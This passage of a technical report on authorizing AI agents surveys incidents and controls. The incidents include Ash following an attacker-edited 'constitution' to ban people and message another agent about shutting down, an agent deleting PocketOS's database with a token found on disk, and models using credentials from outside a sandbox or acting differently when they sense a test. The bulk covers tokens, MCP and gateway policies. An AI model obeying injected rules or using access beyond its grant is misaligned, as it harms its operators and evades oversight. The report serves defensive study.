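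In a slower attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways and a list of banned members. Ash then emailed another agent to try to make it shut down, and removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. This was a form of prompt injection in which the agent had already agreed to treat the attacker's document as a source of rules.

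The agents did resist some attacks. One decoded a hidden message, identified it as an attempt to steal data and refused to pass it on. It also refused more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands and similar tricks.

*aiAuthZ*, which later tested a gateway on scenarios built from these cases, classifies seven of the 11 as identity or authorization failures, two as resource exhaustion, and two as outside the scope of authorization. A high count would support the paper's proposal for an authorization service, but seven looks reasonable, since in the cases above an agent with working access used it for someone who had no authority to direct it.

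### Credentials outside a sandbox

An agent may also use credentials it was not meant to have without any outsider's involvement. Developers test for this by running models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox for tests of its Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos has the same underlying model as Fable, which is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

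Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. Mythos 5.2 is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but it still did this in about one scenario in 32. The agent at PocketOS did something very similar when it picked up a token from an unrelated file.

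It is hard to know how well the 3.1% carries over to ordinary work. The true rate could be much lower, because the scenarios gave the models an opening that a well-built system would not. It could also be higher, if models behave better when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a separate set of automated audits in Anthropic's system card, where Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

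### Which controls would have helped?

The answers in this table are inferences from the published accounts.

| Case | A stricter identity check | A narrower token | A rule on each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens | Yes, if every use had required a private key that the thieves lacked | Partly, by exposing fewer records | Probably, with a limit on bulk exports |
| PocketOS deletion | No, the token was on the user's own machine | Yes, if it allowed only domain changes | Yes, with a delay or outside approval for deletions |
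| Emails given to a non-owner | No, the researcher was not posing as the owner | No, the agent needed to read its mail | Yes, if only the owner could receive the contents |
| Owner impersonated on Discord | Yes, by comparing user IDs | Partly, by protecting the configuration files | Yes, if the rule relied on the user ID |
| Editable constitution | Partly, by ignoring requests from non-owners | Yes for the removals, without the right to remove members | Yes, if the owner had to approve each removal |
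| Credentials outside a sandbox | Only if they were tied to another program or machine | It would limit the harm but not the attempt | Only if the resulting requests passed through the check |

The "yes" for Drift in the first column assumes that Salesloft would have stored the private keys apart from the tokens. If it had kept them together, the thieves could have taken both.

The location of a per-request rule matters as much as its content. The Drift thieves sent their queries straight to Salesforce, so the queries would not have passed through a gateway on a customer's own network. Salesforce could have applied the rule itself. Some of the queries came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates, which a sales chatbot has no obvious reason to use. At PocketOS, the agent called Railway's API directly from the command line with a token it had found on disk. A gateway would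 have helped only if the agent had no other route to Railway, or if the usable token had existed only at the gateway. Railway applies its 48-hour delay when it receives a request, so the delay works whatever route the request takes.

In the Discord cases, a stricter identity check would have to verify the person giving the orders, because better proof of Ash's own identity would have changed nothing. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions, but they note that this fix is specific to Discord and that other channels may not offer such an ID. Even with a perfect check of the speaker, the researcher's edits to the constitution would have carried the owner's authority if Ash's real owner had asked it to follow that document. *aiAuthZ* describes the same limit in its own design, where only the rules on a user's arguments and request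 rates constrain an injection that acts under that user's authority.

A rule against giving mail to strangers is also harder to enforce than it looks in the table. When Jarvis disclosed the planted data, the mail service received a request to read an email and Discord received a message, neither of which was suspicious by itself. The checking service would have to detect that the message contained private mail and that the recipient was not the owner.

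### What selected incidents cannot show about frequency

None of these cases shows how often such failures occur. The Drift theft and the PocketOS deletion became public because they did visible damage. *Agents of Chaos* invited people to cause failures and states that it did not aim to estimate their frequency. It also did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, so the successful attack does not show how often impersonation works.

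Selection can hide incidents as well as exaggerate them. Delinea points out that a company will notice a deleted database but may never notice an agent that read or copied a table it should not have. Surveys do not solve this problem. *aiAuthZ* cites one in which 88% of organisations had a confirmed or suspected AI agent security incident within a year, but "suspected" could include almost anything, and the figure counts organisations rather than agents or requests.

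Calculating an incident rate requires counting the times nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) comes closest to providing such a rate. It covers Claude models that gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

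Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, about 2%, showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, so dividing the four incidents by 481 million gives a misleadingly low rate. All four came from security evaluations that one partner had built, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. The incidents are therefore little help in estimating how often a company's agent misuses a token at work. To measure that, the company would need a record of each action its agents took with their credentials, including the ones that caused no trouble.

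## How far can the credential itself limit its use?

An organisation needs a gateway less if the agent's credential cannot do much. A restriction inside the token also applies however the request arrives, including through a direct command-line call like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. But the receiving service has to read and enforce the restriction.

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which consist of a list of statements, called claims, and the authorization server's signature over them. Slightly simplified, the invoice agent's 09:00 token contains these claims:

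```
{ "sub": "accounts-department",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "aud": "company-platform",
  "scope": "mail.read payments.create",
  "exp": "10:00" }
```

The "sub" claim names the party the agent acts for, "aud" the audience and "exp" the expiry time. Changing any claim invalidates the signature.

### A shorter lifetime

If the authorization server changes "exp" to 09:05, the maximum loss falls from €3 million to 10 × 5 × €5,000 = €250,000. The payment API only has to check the current time, and a thief who finds the token in yesterday's log can't use it.

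But the agent has to work all day, so its runtime renews the token every five minutes. If the server rechecks only identity at renewal, a hijacked agent passes every time. With twelve tokens an hour at €250,000 each, the limit is then €3 million an hour again.

Renewal helps against a hijack only if the server checks something the hijack would change. For example, the payment API could report each payment to the server, and the server could refuse the 09:05 renewal because the agent had paid out €200,000 in five minutes, compared with €74,000 on a normal day.

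A thief with a copy of the refresh token can also renew access, as the Drift thieves could. Refresh token rotation is a partial defence, in which the server issues a new refresh token at each renewal and cancels the old one. If a thief and the client both hold copies, whichever renews second presents a cancelled token, and the server can then withdraw the whole grant. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires rotation for public clients, such as desktop programs, which cannot keep a secret. It also recommends short-lived access tokens but does not specify a lifetime. Rotation does not stop a hijacked agent, because there is only one copy of the refresh token and the runtime always presents the latest.

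### A separate token for each service

The invoice agent's token works for both the mailbox and the payment API. The platform could give them separate audiences and issue two tokens:

```
{ "aud": "mailbox",      "scope": "mail.read",       "exp": "09:05" }
{ "aud": "payments-api", "scope": "payments.create", "exp": "09:05" }
```

The client names the service it wants in a "resource" parameter, the authorization server copies the name into the token, and the service rejects any token that names a different audience. Someone who copies the mailbox token from the mail service's logs cannot use it to make payments. A dishonest operator also cannot use the tokens its service receives at other services, which matters for agents that connect to many MCP servers run by different companies.

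The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires clients to send the resource parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it. If the authorization server does not support it, the tokens it issues may lack the audience that MCP servers must check for. An MCP server that calls another API must get a separate token for that API and must not pass on the one it received.

According to WorkOS (2026), which sells authorization software, developers still widely omit the resource parameter and the audience check, although the resource parameter has been mandatory since June 2025.

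Separate tokens do not help if the hijacked agent holds both. They help more if the company also splits the agent so that the component that reads the mail never receives the payment token.

### A token that needs a private key

The usual way to make an OAuth token sender-constrained is Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, one of the IETF's numbered standards, describe it as a way to detect replayed access and refresh tokens. It works like this:

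1. The agent's runtime generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it sends the public key with a short signed proof. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For every request, the runtime signs a fresh proof with the private key.
4. The payment API checks that the proof is recent, fits the request, and comes from the key whose fingerprint is in the token.

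With the encoding removed, the 09:12 payment request would have these headers:

```
Authorization: DPoP ACCESS-TOKEN
DPoP: { "htm": "POST", "htu": "payments-api/mcp",
        "iat": "09:12:04", "jti": "8f3a",
        "ath": "HASH-OF-TOKEN" }  + signature
```

A thief who copied the token from a log at 09:20 cannot produce the proof, so the API refuses the thief's payments. But when the fraudulent invoice makes the model write a call for €4,900, the runtime signs a proof for that call as it does for every other. Keeping the private key in a security chip would stop an attacker from copying it, but the runtime could still use it to sign a proof for the fraudulent call.

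The proof also covers less of an MCP request than one might expect. It includes the web method ("htm") and the address ("htu"), but not the body. MCP clients send every tool call as a POST, usually to the same address, so on a platform with one MCP server a proof for reading an email looks just like a proof for paying €5,000. Someone who intercepted a request could attach the proof to a different body, unless the API remembers the "jti" identifiers it has already seen and rejects repeats. (Encryption on the connection makes the interception itself difficult.)

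### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

The sub-agent that reads PDF attachments has no reason to pay anyone. With token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, standardised, the invoice agent's runtime can trade its own token for one that suits the sub-agent. It sends the authorization server a request like this:

```
grant_type:     token-exchange
subject_token:  THE-INVOICE-AGENT'S-TOKEN
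actor_token:    A-TOKEN-IDENTIFYING-THE-PDF-READER
audience:       mailbox
scope:          mail.read
```

The server's reply contains a new token:

```
{ "sub": "accounts-department",
  "act": { "sub": "pdf-reader",
           "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" } },
  "aud": "mailbox", "scope": "mail.read", "exp": "09:17" }
```

The "act" claim names the current actor, with earlier actors nested inside it. The standard calls this delegation. The standard also allows impersonation, where the new token makes the call appear to come from the accounts department itself, so the log has no record of the sub-agent. Malicious instructions in a PDF could still make the sub-agent read mail it should not, but the mailbox token cannot create a payment.

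The authorization server decides how much to narrow the new token, and the standard does not require it to narrow the token at all. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, objects that the nested list of actors is "informational only". Sweeney also describes a flaw reported to the IETF's OAuth working group in February 2026. A compromised service in the middle of a chain can submit a subject token from one task with an actor token from another. The server then signs a valid token for a delegation that never took place.

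Otsuka and colleagues similarly conclude that OAuth as a whole handles a single hand-off well but lacks a way to deal with chains of them. Two drafts try to fill parts of this gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and validate the list of actors, which differ in how much of the list each service can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the acting agent across several kinds of token. A better list of actors would help an investigator, but it would not by itself limit the next payment.

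### One payee and one amount

Scopes are too coarse for an agent that pays bills. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, therefore added a parameter called authorization_details, which describes the permission as structured data. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of a transfer of €45 to Merchant A, which a scope cannot express. The invoice agent's payment to Northgate Paper would look like this:

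```
"authorization_details": [
  { "type": "payment_initiation",
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1850.00" },
    "creditorName": "Northgate Paper",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE00 1234 5678" } } ]
```

This limits both a thief and a hijacked agent, which a private key does not do. Whoever sends the request, the only payment it can make is €1,850 to Northgate's account.

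The claim does not limit how often the holder can do this. If the token lasts five minutes and the API accepts ten payments a minute, a hijacked agent could pay Northgate's invoice 50 times, or €92,500. At least the company would know whom to ask for the money. To allow only one payment, the API has to record that somebody has used the token, or refuse a second payment for the same invoice number. (An agent that can get a fresh single-use token whenever it asks can also just keep asking.)

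Who fills in the payment details also matters. In online banking, a customer sees the payee and the amount on a screen and approves them, but the invoice agent has no customer to do this. If the model fills in the account number from the fraudster's email and the authorization server signs whatever it receives, the credential will authorize a payment to the fraudster, however narrow its limits. To prevent this, the server would have to take the account number from the supplier records or have someone in accounts approve it.

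The standard leaves the definition of each type of detail to the parties that use it. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that clients now depend on private agreements to learn which fields a service expects, and proposes a way to look them up. An earlier version of the draft included a new error for requests with insufficient details. The error could include a corrected set of details for the client to use in its next token request, which would help a hijacked client as well as an honest one.

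### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server for each hand-off. Macaroons, a token design that Google researchers published in 2014, let the holder restrict what a token permits without contacting anyone. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Someone who has only the code cannot recover the key.

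The payment platform keeps a secret *K* and starts the chain. Each restriction, which the designers call a caveat, adds a link:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "invoice-agent, 09:00")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = payments.create")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "payee = Northgate Paper, account on file")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount_eur <= 1850")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time < 09:17")
```

The finished token contains the first message, the four caveats in plain text, and s4. A holder can add a fifth caveat by computing s5 from s4. Removing the fourth caveat would require s3, which the holder cannot recover from s4. The payment API has *K*, so it recomputes the chain, compares the result with s4, and checks every caveat against the request.

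Biscuit tokens do the same with public-key signatures instead of the shared secret. Any service that has the issuer's public key can verify a Biscuit, whereas a service that can verify a macaroon could also create new ones. Biscuit restrictions are small logic rules, so they can depend on several facts about a request.

For the invoice agent, the added caveats limit only an attacker who can't get the earlier version of the token. The runtime could receive the broad token, add the caveats for one invoice, and give only the narrow token to the component that talks to the payment API. An attacker who takes over that component can then pay only one supplier, and only one amount. But an attacker who controls the runtime can avoid the later caveats, because the runtime still has the token ending in s1.

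A caveat also cannot enforce a cumulative limit by itself. A macaroon can include the caveat "no more than €100,000 a day", but another system must keep the running total.

### Revocation and tokens verified offline

A service can verify a signed token offline, with only a public key and a clock. This is fast, and the service keeps working if the authorization server goes down. But the service receives no notice when a token is revoked. If the company disables the invoice agent at 09:30, a payment API that verifies offline will accept the 09:00 token until 10:00. At €50,000 a minute, the agent could pay out up to €1.5 million in the 30 minutes after the company disabled it.

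One remedy is introspection, where the API checks with the authorization server on each request that the token is still active. This adds a round trip to every call, and if the server does not respond, the API must either refuse all requests or accept tokens that may no longer be active. Many services cache the result for a minute or so to save time, a shortcut Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

Alternatively, the authorization server can send the API a message when someone revokes a grant. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines signals of this kind for events such as a terminated session. The API has to subscribe to the signals, act on them, and keep a record of which tokens to refuse until those tokens expire. If a message is lost, the API will keep accepting the token it should have refused.

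A small change to the earlier formula shows what faster revocation is worth. If *D* is the time until someone notices the hijack and revokes the grant, and *P* is the time until the API stops accepting the token, then

*L* ≤ *r* × (*D* + *P*) × *m*

Suppose the accounts department takes two hours to notice. With 60-minute tokens verified offline, the agent may have renewed just before the revocation, so *P* can be 60 minutes and the bound is €9 million. Five-minute tokens reduce it to €6.25 million, and an instant signal to €6 million. Moving from five-minute tokens to an instant signal makes little difference in this example because most of the exposure comes from the two hours before anyone notices.

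Macaroons and Biscuits can have the same delay. Holders make narrower copies offline, so the issuer may not know how many exist. It can still block the original token and all its copies by publishing the original's identifier, if the receiving services check for it.

### What the receiving service must understand

Every restriction described so far depends on the payment API checking it. The general rule for JSON Web Tokens is that recipients ignore claims they do not recognise. This keeps old software working when someone adds a claim, but it is a bad default for restrictions, because an API that does not recognise a restriction will not enforce it.

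| Restriction | Who adds it | An API that does not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | Authorization server | Rare, since nearly all check it |
| Audience | Authorization server, at the client's request | Accepts tokens meant for other services |
| Private key | Authorization server, from the client's public key | May accept the token as an ordinary bearer token |
| Smaller scope, by token exchange | Authorization server | Enforces it only if it already distinguishes those scopes |
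| Payee and amount | Authorization server | Ignores them and applies the scope alone |
| Caveats in a macaroon or Biscuit | Any holder | Refuses the request |

The macaroon row is different because a verifier must confirm that every caveat is met, so it rejects a token with a caveat it doesn't recognize. An API that doesn't support macaroons rejects the token too. This is safe, but it also blocks legitimate payments.

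An authorization server that uses authorization details can cause a similar refusal by leaving the payments.create scope out of the token. An older API that checks only the scope would then reject the request. If the server includes both, the older API will find the scope, ignore the €1,850 limit in the authorization details, and allow a €5,000 payment to anyone.

A customer cannot narrow a token beyond what the provider's software can check. If Railway's tokens could not permit domain changes while forbidding volume deletions, PocketOS could not have created that restriction by adding its own claim to the token.

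### What MCP changed in July 2026

The revision of 28 July 2026 made several changes to authorization, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists mostly as minor ones:

- Authorization servers should identify themselves in the reply that carries a user's approval back to the client. Clients must compare that identity, when present, with the server they expected.
- Clients must not reuse their own login credentials for one authorization server at another.
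- Clients that register automatically must state what type of application they are, because some authorization servers were rejecting desktop and command-line programs.
- Automatic registration is itself on the way out. The preferred method is now for a client to publish a document about itself at a web address, which then serves as its identifier.

The identity check addresses mix-up attacks. Suppose the invoice agent's client uses two authorization servers, one of them run by a criminal. The criminal may be able to trick the client into sending the legitimate server's approval code to the criminal's server. The check detects the switch before the client sends the code. It is still incomplete because a client may proceed if the reply contains no identity and the server never advertised one. A future revision of the Model Context Protocol is expected to require servers to include the identity.

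*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) also lists clearer rules for finding the right authorization server, requesting refresh tokens, and keeping old scopes when a client requests more. Tabata concludes that none of the changes is a fundamentally new authorization concept and that earlier revisions already contained the core rules.

The revision kept authorization optional. It also kept plain bearer tokens, the audience rules and the ban on passing tokens along. The specification's list of the standards it is based on does not include DPoP, token exchange or authorization details.

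Nearly all the changes therefore concern how a client gets a token from the right server, and they do very little to narrow what the client can do with it. The rule about old scopes slightly broadens what the client can do, because the client adds each new scope to its old ones. An invoice agent that needs to delete a draft payment once, at 09:15, may therefore keep the permission to delete for the rest of the day. If a server does not tell the client which scopes a request needs, the client falls back to requesting every scope the server lists, which the specification intends to be a minimal set.

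In the August roadmap for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the maintainers plan to finish an MCP specification for DPoP and to use token exchange in a standard method for delegation. They write that current authorization is built around a person approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents whose user is not present. They also acknowledge that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens.

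Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with revisions to the specification. A company that connects its agent to an MCP server should therefore test whether the server rejects tokens issued for a different audience.

### Proposals for agent credentials

Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. The OAuth working group discussed some of this work at a series of meetings in September 2026, but Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal there does not make it a standard.

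An invocation-bound token would permit only one exact call. It would contain a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the tool's name and all the arguments, and the API would hash the request it received and compare the two. If the agent changed the account number after the accounts manager approved a €1,850 payment to Northgate, the hashes would not match and the API would refuse the payment. DPoP could not detect that change because its proof does not cover the request body. But the issuer has to see the call before it can hash it. If the model has already put a fraudster's account number in the call and the issuer approves it without checking, the token will authorize payment to that account. Neither the core OAuth standards nor MCP requires such tokens.

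Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes tying the credential to the agent's tools instead. The agent's certificate contains a hash of its complete tool configuration, and access stops if the current configuration gives a different hash. If the invoice agent's runtime gained a bulk-payment tool at 11:00, the certificate would stop working until someone authorized the change. Zhou reports a verification time of about 97 microseconds for the basic version, so the check adds little delay. But for closed-source tools the hash covers only the public description, so a vendor could change the code without changing the hash. The hash also deliberately leaves out the conversation and the agent's memory, so a fraudulent invoice would not affect it.

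Sweeney's draft, dated 28 July 2026, is the most complete of these designs for the invoice agent's situation. It combines DPoP, token exchange and authorization details in one "delegation token". The token specifies the user, the agent, the permitted operations and the resources they apply to, and can cap the number of calls. Sweeney recommends a lifetime of 15 minutes and forbids lifetimes longer than an hour.

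The cap on calls replaces *r* × *T* in the formula. If the invoice agent's token permits ten payments, the bound is 10 × €5,000 = €50,000, however fast the agent sends them. With one token every 15 minutes, the bound is €200,000 an hour instead of €3 million. This holds only if the server does not issue several tokens at once.

When one agent delegates to another, the server checks that the new permissions are a strict subset of the old ones and signs a receipt linking the two tokens, as a defence against the mismatched-token attack. A revoked token must stop working within one second, and all tokens derived from it within five seconds. Sweeney contrasts this with another draft that follows the macaroon approach, where holders narrow tokens offline. His design requires the server at every hand-off in return for fast revocation.

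If the agent requests more than the user's policies allow, the server sends an approval request to the user's phone or other registered device. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this method can keep up with autonomous agents. The draft also requires fresh consent when a grant expires or the agent's operator changes, but it does not list ordinary renewals within an existing grant. A hijacked invoice agent could therefore make its next ten payments without the user being asked, unless a security event had triggered another check by the server.

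The draft is one person's proposal and has no formal standing at the IETF. Sweeney acknowledges some of its limits, for example that the agent supplies its own model name and that an operator could swap the model without invalidating the credential.

Most existing APIs could not read a delegation token, so Sweeney's design never sends it to them. The delegation server keeps the user's real OAuth tokens and API keys in a vault, similar to the one in an earlier draft, Credential Broker for Agents. The agent sends the server its delegation token, a DPoP proof and the operation it wants. The server checks the operation against the token, calls the API with the real credential, and returns only the response. Sweeney hopes that APIs will eventually accept the narrow permissions directly and make this extra step unnecessary. Until they do, giving the invoice agent a narrow credential requires a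 server that handles every payment and can refuse it.

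## How does a gateway check traffic to tools, APIs and models?

Sweeney's delegation server is a gateway, but a gateway doesn't need a new kind of token. The company can put a gateway in front of its existing payment API and move the API's token there from the agent's runtime. The agent then calls the gateway with a credential that works only there.

The examples below are two deployed products with similar names. Google's Agent Gateway is a managed service for agents that run on Google's cloud, and agentgateway is a separate open-source project.

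### One payment through the gateway

At 09:12 the agent calls create_payment for Northgate Paper's €1,850, as before, but the request now goes to the gateway:

1. The gateway identifies the agent, and the user or department it acts for, from a certificate or token.
2. It parses the request to find the operation and its arguments: the supplier, the account and the amount.
3. It evaluates the company's policy, using its own record of earlier payments as well as the request.
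4. It allows the payment, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves.
5. If it allows the payment, it replaces the agent's credential with the payment API's real token.
6. It forwards the request.
7. It inspects the reply and may remove parts of it before the agent receives it.
8. It logs the decision and the outcome.

MCP traffic is harder to parse than most web traffic. Web gateways normally decide by address, headers and caller, but MCP puts all of a server's tools behind one address. Jausovec (2026), in *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway*, points out that a gateway limited to paths and headers cannot tell those tools apart. The "Mcp-Name" header that MCP introduced in July 2026 helps, but most arguments are still only in the body. If a gateway relies on the header, some component also needs to compare it with the body, because a request labelled read_mail could otherwise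 contain a payment.

In Jausovec's examples, the gateway applies its rules twice. When the agent's client requests the list of tools, the gateway removes the ones this agent may not use, so the model never reads their descriptions. The gateway then checks each call, and only this second check is a security boundary, because anyone who knows the name of a hidden tool can write a call to it by hand.

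Gateways run their checks in different orders. According to agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails*, agentgateway validates the token, selects the servers the caller may reach, runs any checks on the arguments, and then checks the tool's name. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a gateway that first verifies that an access rule lets the agent reach the service, then looks the service up in a registry of approved tools, and finally inspects the content.

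Gateways also differ in what they do when no rule applies. Google's gateway refuses any connection that no rule allows. According to Jausovec, agentgateway allows everything if it has no authorization rules, and if it has only "deny" rules, it allows anything they don't deny. If the platform's engineers added a bulk-payment tool, last month's list of forbidden tools would let the agent use it, while a list of permitted tools would block it until someone added it.

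Inspecting the reply matters more for mail than for payments. The fraudulent invoice reaches the model at 09:10 as the reply to a read_mail call, so the gateway could scan it for injected instructions before passing it on. Google sells a content filter called Model Armor for this. A gateway can withhold the reply to a payment request, but by then the payment API has created the payment. An agent that receives an error instead of a confirmation may retry and pay twice.

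*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) requires the gateway to write a log entry before it forwards a request, and to refuse the request if it cannot reach the log. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so editing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Deleting the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks intact, so Muruaga recommends regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere else. Because the gateway writes the entry before the payment, the company would want a second entry to record the result when the reply arrives.

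### A payment policy and three decisions

Here is a short policy for the invoice agent, in plain language rather than any product's syntax:

```
agent:         invoice-agent, for the accounts department

read_mail:     allow

create_payment:
  payees:      Northgate Paper     DE00 1234 5678
               Harbour Cleaning    DE00 8765 4321
  refuse if    the account is not the one listed for the payee
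  refuse if    amount_eur > 5000
  hold if      paid_today + amount_eur > 25000
  otherwise    allow

other tools:   refuse
```

Three requests from one morning get three different decisions:

| Time | Request | Paid so far that day | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | €1,850 to Northgate Paper, DE00 1234 5678 | €0 | Allow |
| 09:14 | €4,900 to Northgate Paper, DE00 9999 0000 | €1,850 | Refuse, because the account is not the listed one |
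| 11:40 | €1,600 to Harbour Cleaning, DE00 8765 4321 | €23,900 | Hold, because the total would be €25,500 |

The 09:14 request comes from the fraudulent invoice. The token's scope and the payment API's own limit both permit it, and only the payee list stops it. The list works because the accounts staff maintain it. If the agent could add a supplier's new bank details itself, the fraudster could get past the list by adding one more instruction to the email.

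The daily cap of €25,000 is far below the €74,000 that the department pays out on a normal day. At €1,850 per invoice, the agent can pay 13 without approval, and the other 27 wait for someone in accounts, who might approve them in one sitting. A higher cap would leave fewer invoices to approve but increase the possible loss. Under the current limits, a hijacked agent can pay out at most €25,000 a day without a person's approval, and only to listed suppliers, whereas the token alone allowed it to pay €3 million an hour to anyone.

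A gateway can miscount spending when requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has paid €23,900 and makes two simultaneous requests for €1,000 each. If the gateway reads the total for both requests before updating it, each appears to bring the total to €24,900 and both pass, although together they bring it to €25,900. Muruaga therefore requires the gateway to decide requests one at a time and update the budget before each action runs. A company that runs several copies of the gateway needs one counter for all of them. If the payment API rejects a payment, the gateway can subtract the amount from the total. If the API never replies, it is safer to assume that the payment went through.

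### Holding a payment for a person

Nobody in accounts will answer within the time a gateway normally waits. The sample configurations in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* give an outside checking service one second to respond, and agentgateway's *Release notes* list a default of two seconds for a similar service. So the gateway would refuse the 11:40 request with a message that approval is pending, contact the accounts staff directly, and let the agent resend the call later. It should not pass the question through the agent, because a hijacked agent could answer it itself.

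Muruaga's design authorizes the second attempt with an approval token that works only once and in only one session. Like an invocation-bound token, it contains a hash of the action and its parameters, so the agent cannot use it to pay a different account.

The design uses a score to decide which actions need approval:

*I* = *w*₁ × irreversibility + *w*₂ × potential damage + *w*₃ × data sensitivity

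Each of the three factors runs from 0 to 1, and an action whose score exceeds a set threshold needs a token. The organisation has to choose the weights, the threshold and the values for each type of action. The formula makes those judgements explicit and consistent.

A detailed refusal message can help both an honest agent and an attacker. agentgateway's guardrails return their rejection message as a failed tool result, and Google's plain-language policies, described below, give the agent a readable reason that it can pass on to the user. This helps when the agent has made an honest mistake, but Muruaga assumes an attacker who learns the limits by watching which requests fail. If the message gives the maximum as €5,000, such an attacker can request €4,999.

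### Adding the credential at the gateway

Credential injection means adding the real credential to a request at a proxy, so that the agent never holds it. For the 09:12 payment, the authorization header changes on the way:

```
agent to gateway:         Authorization: Bearer GATEWAY-TOKEN
gateway to payment API:   Authorization: Bearer PAYMENT-API-TOKEN
```

Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, compares injection with shorter lifetimes and sender-constrained tokens. Both make a leaked credential less useful, whereas injection leaves the agent without a service credential to leak. Hartman's draft Credential Broker for Agents, from March 2026, includes injection but prefers to give the agent a short-lived, sender-constrained token. Posta thinks most companies should prefer injection, because a sender-constrained token needs the receiving service to check the proof, and GitHub's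 personal tokens, ordinary API keys and most tokens for business software have no such check. Posta's preference is unsurprising, given that Posta works on a commercial version of agentgateway that does injection, but it is true that a company can't make GitHub add the check.

Some credentials the gateway can obtain by itself, by exchanging the token it received for one that the next service accepts. GitHub and Slack offer no such exchange with a company's own login system, so Posta describes a longer route:

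1. A user's agent calls the GitHub tool for the first time.
2. The gateway finds no GitHub token for this user, refuses the call and returns a web address.
3. The user opens the address in a browser and approves access at GitHub.
4. The gateway's token service stores the resulting access and refresh tokens under that user's identity and that service.
5. The agent repeats the call, and the gateway adds the token. The agent receives only GitHub's reply.

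Injection would have helped in a case like PocketOS, provided the agent couldn't find another copy of the token. Injection alone would not stop an agent from paying the fraudulent invoice. A hijacked agent doesn't need the payment token if it can send a payment request to the gateway, which adds the token to any request the policy allows. With no policy, the gateway would pay the fraudster, as the runtime did.

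A thief who copies the gateway token can use it to send any payment the policy allows until the token expires, so Posta goes a little too far in also writing that nothing on the agent's side of the connection is worth stealing. The company can fix this more easily than it could fix the same problem with GitHub, because it runs both ends of the connection and can require the agent to prove that it holds a private key. Google's gateway requires this proof by default for the identities it gives to agents.

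The gateway's token store is a more serious worry. It may contain every employee's GitHub, Slack and Salesforce tokens, which Posta acknowledges makes it a high-value target. Hartman's draft rates a compromise of the broker as critical. A March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a model gateway that held API keys for dozens of providers, motivated the draft. Its main precaution is to separate the component that authorizes requests from the one that handles credentials.

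How much an agent can reach also depends on which version of a feature the company uses. Google Cloud says its credential vault encrypts users' tokens and the gateway decrypts them, so agents in its Gemini Enterprise product never have access to them. It says the vault also works with Google's development kit for agents, which retrieves credentials and adds them to outgoing requests. This keeps keys out of configuration files, but the kit is part of the agent's own program, so the credential seems to be within the agent's reach.

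A gateway that serves several tools must also keep their credentials apart. Jausovec's example puts a documentation server and an operations server behind one address and attaches the operations token only to the operations server.

### *aiAuthZ*: a signature on each user's message

The gateway first identifies both an agent and a user. The agent can prove its identity with a certificate, but the gateway often has to rely on the runtime alone to identify the user giving the instructions. *aiAuthZ* is designed to remove that reliance.

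Each user has a secret key, which the gateway also holds. When the user writes to the agent, their software computes a tag over five things:

```
tag = HMAC(user's key,
           user, session, hash of the message,
           single-use number, time)
```

The gateway accepts the message if its timestamp is within 300 seconds of the current time, the tag is correct, and nobody has used the number before. Someone who intercepts the message therefore can't send it a second time. The time window also limits how many numbers the gateway has to store, since it can delete each one once a message with that number would be too old to accept.

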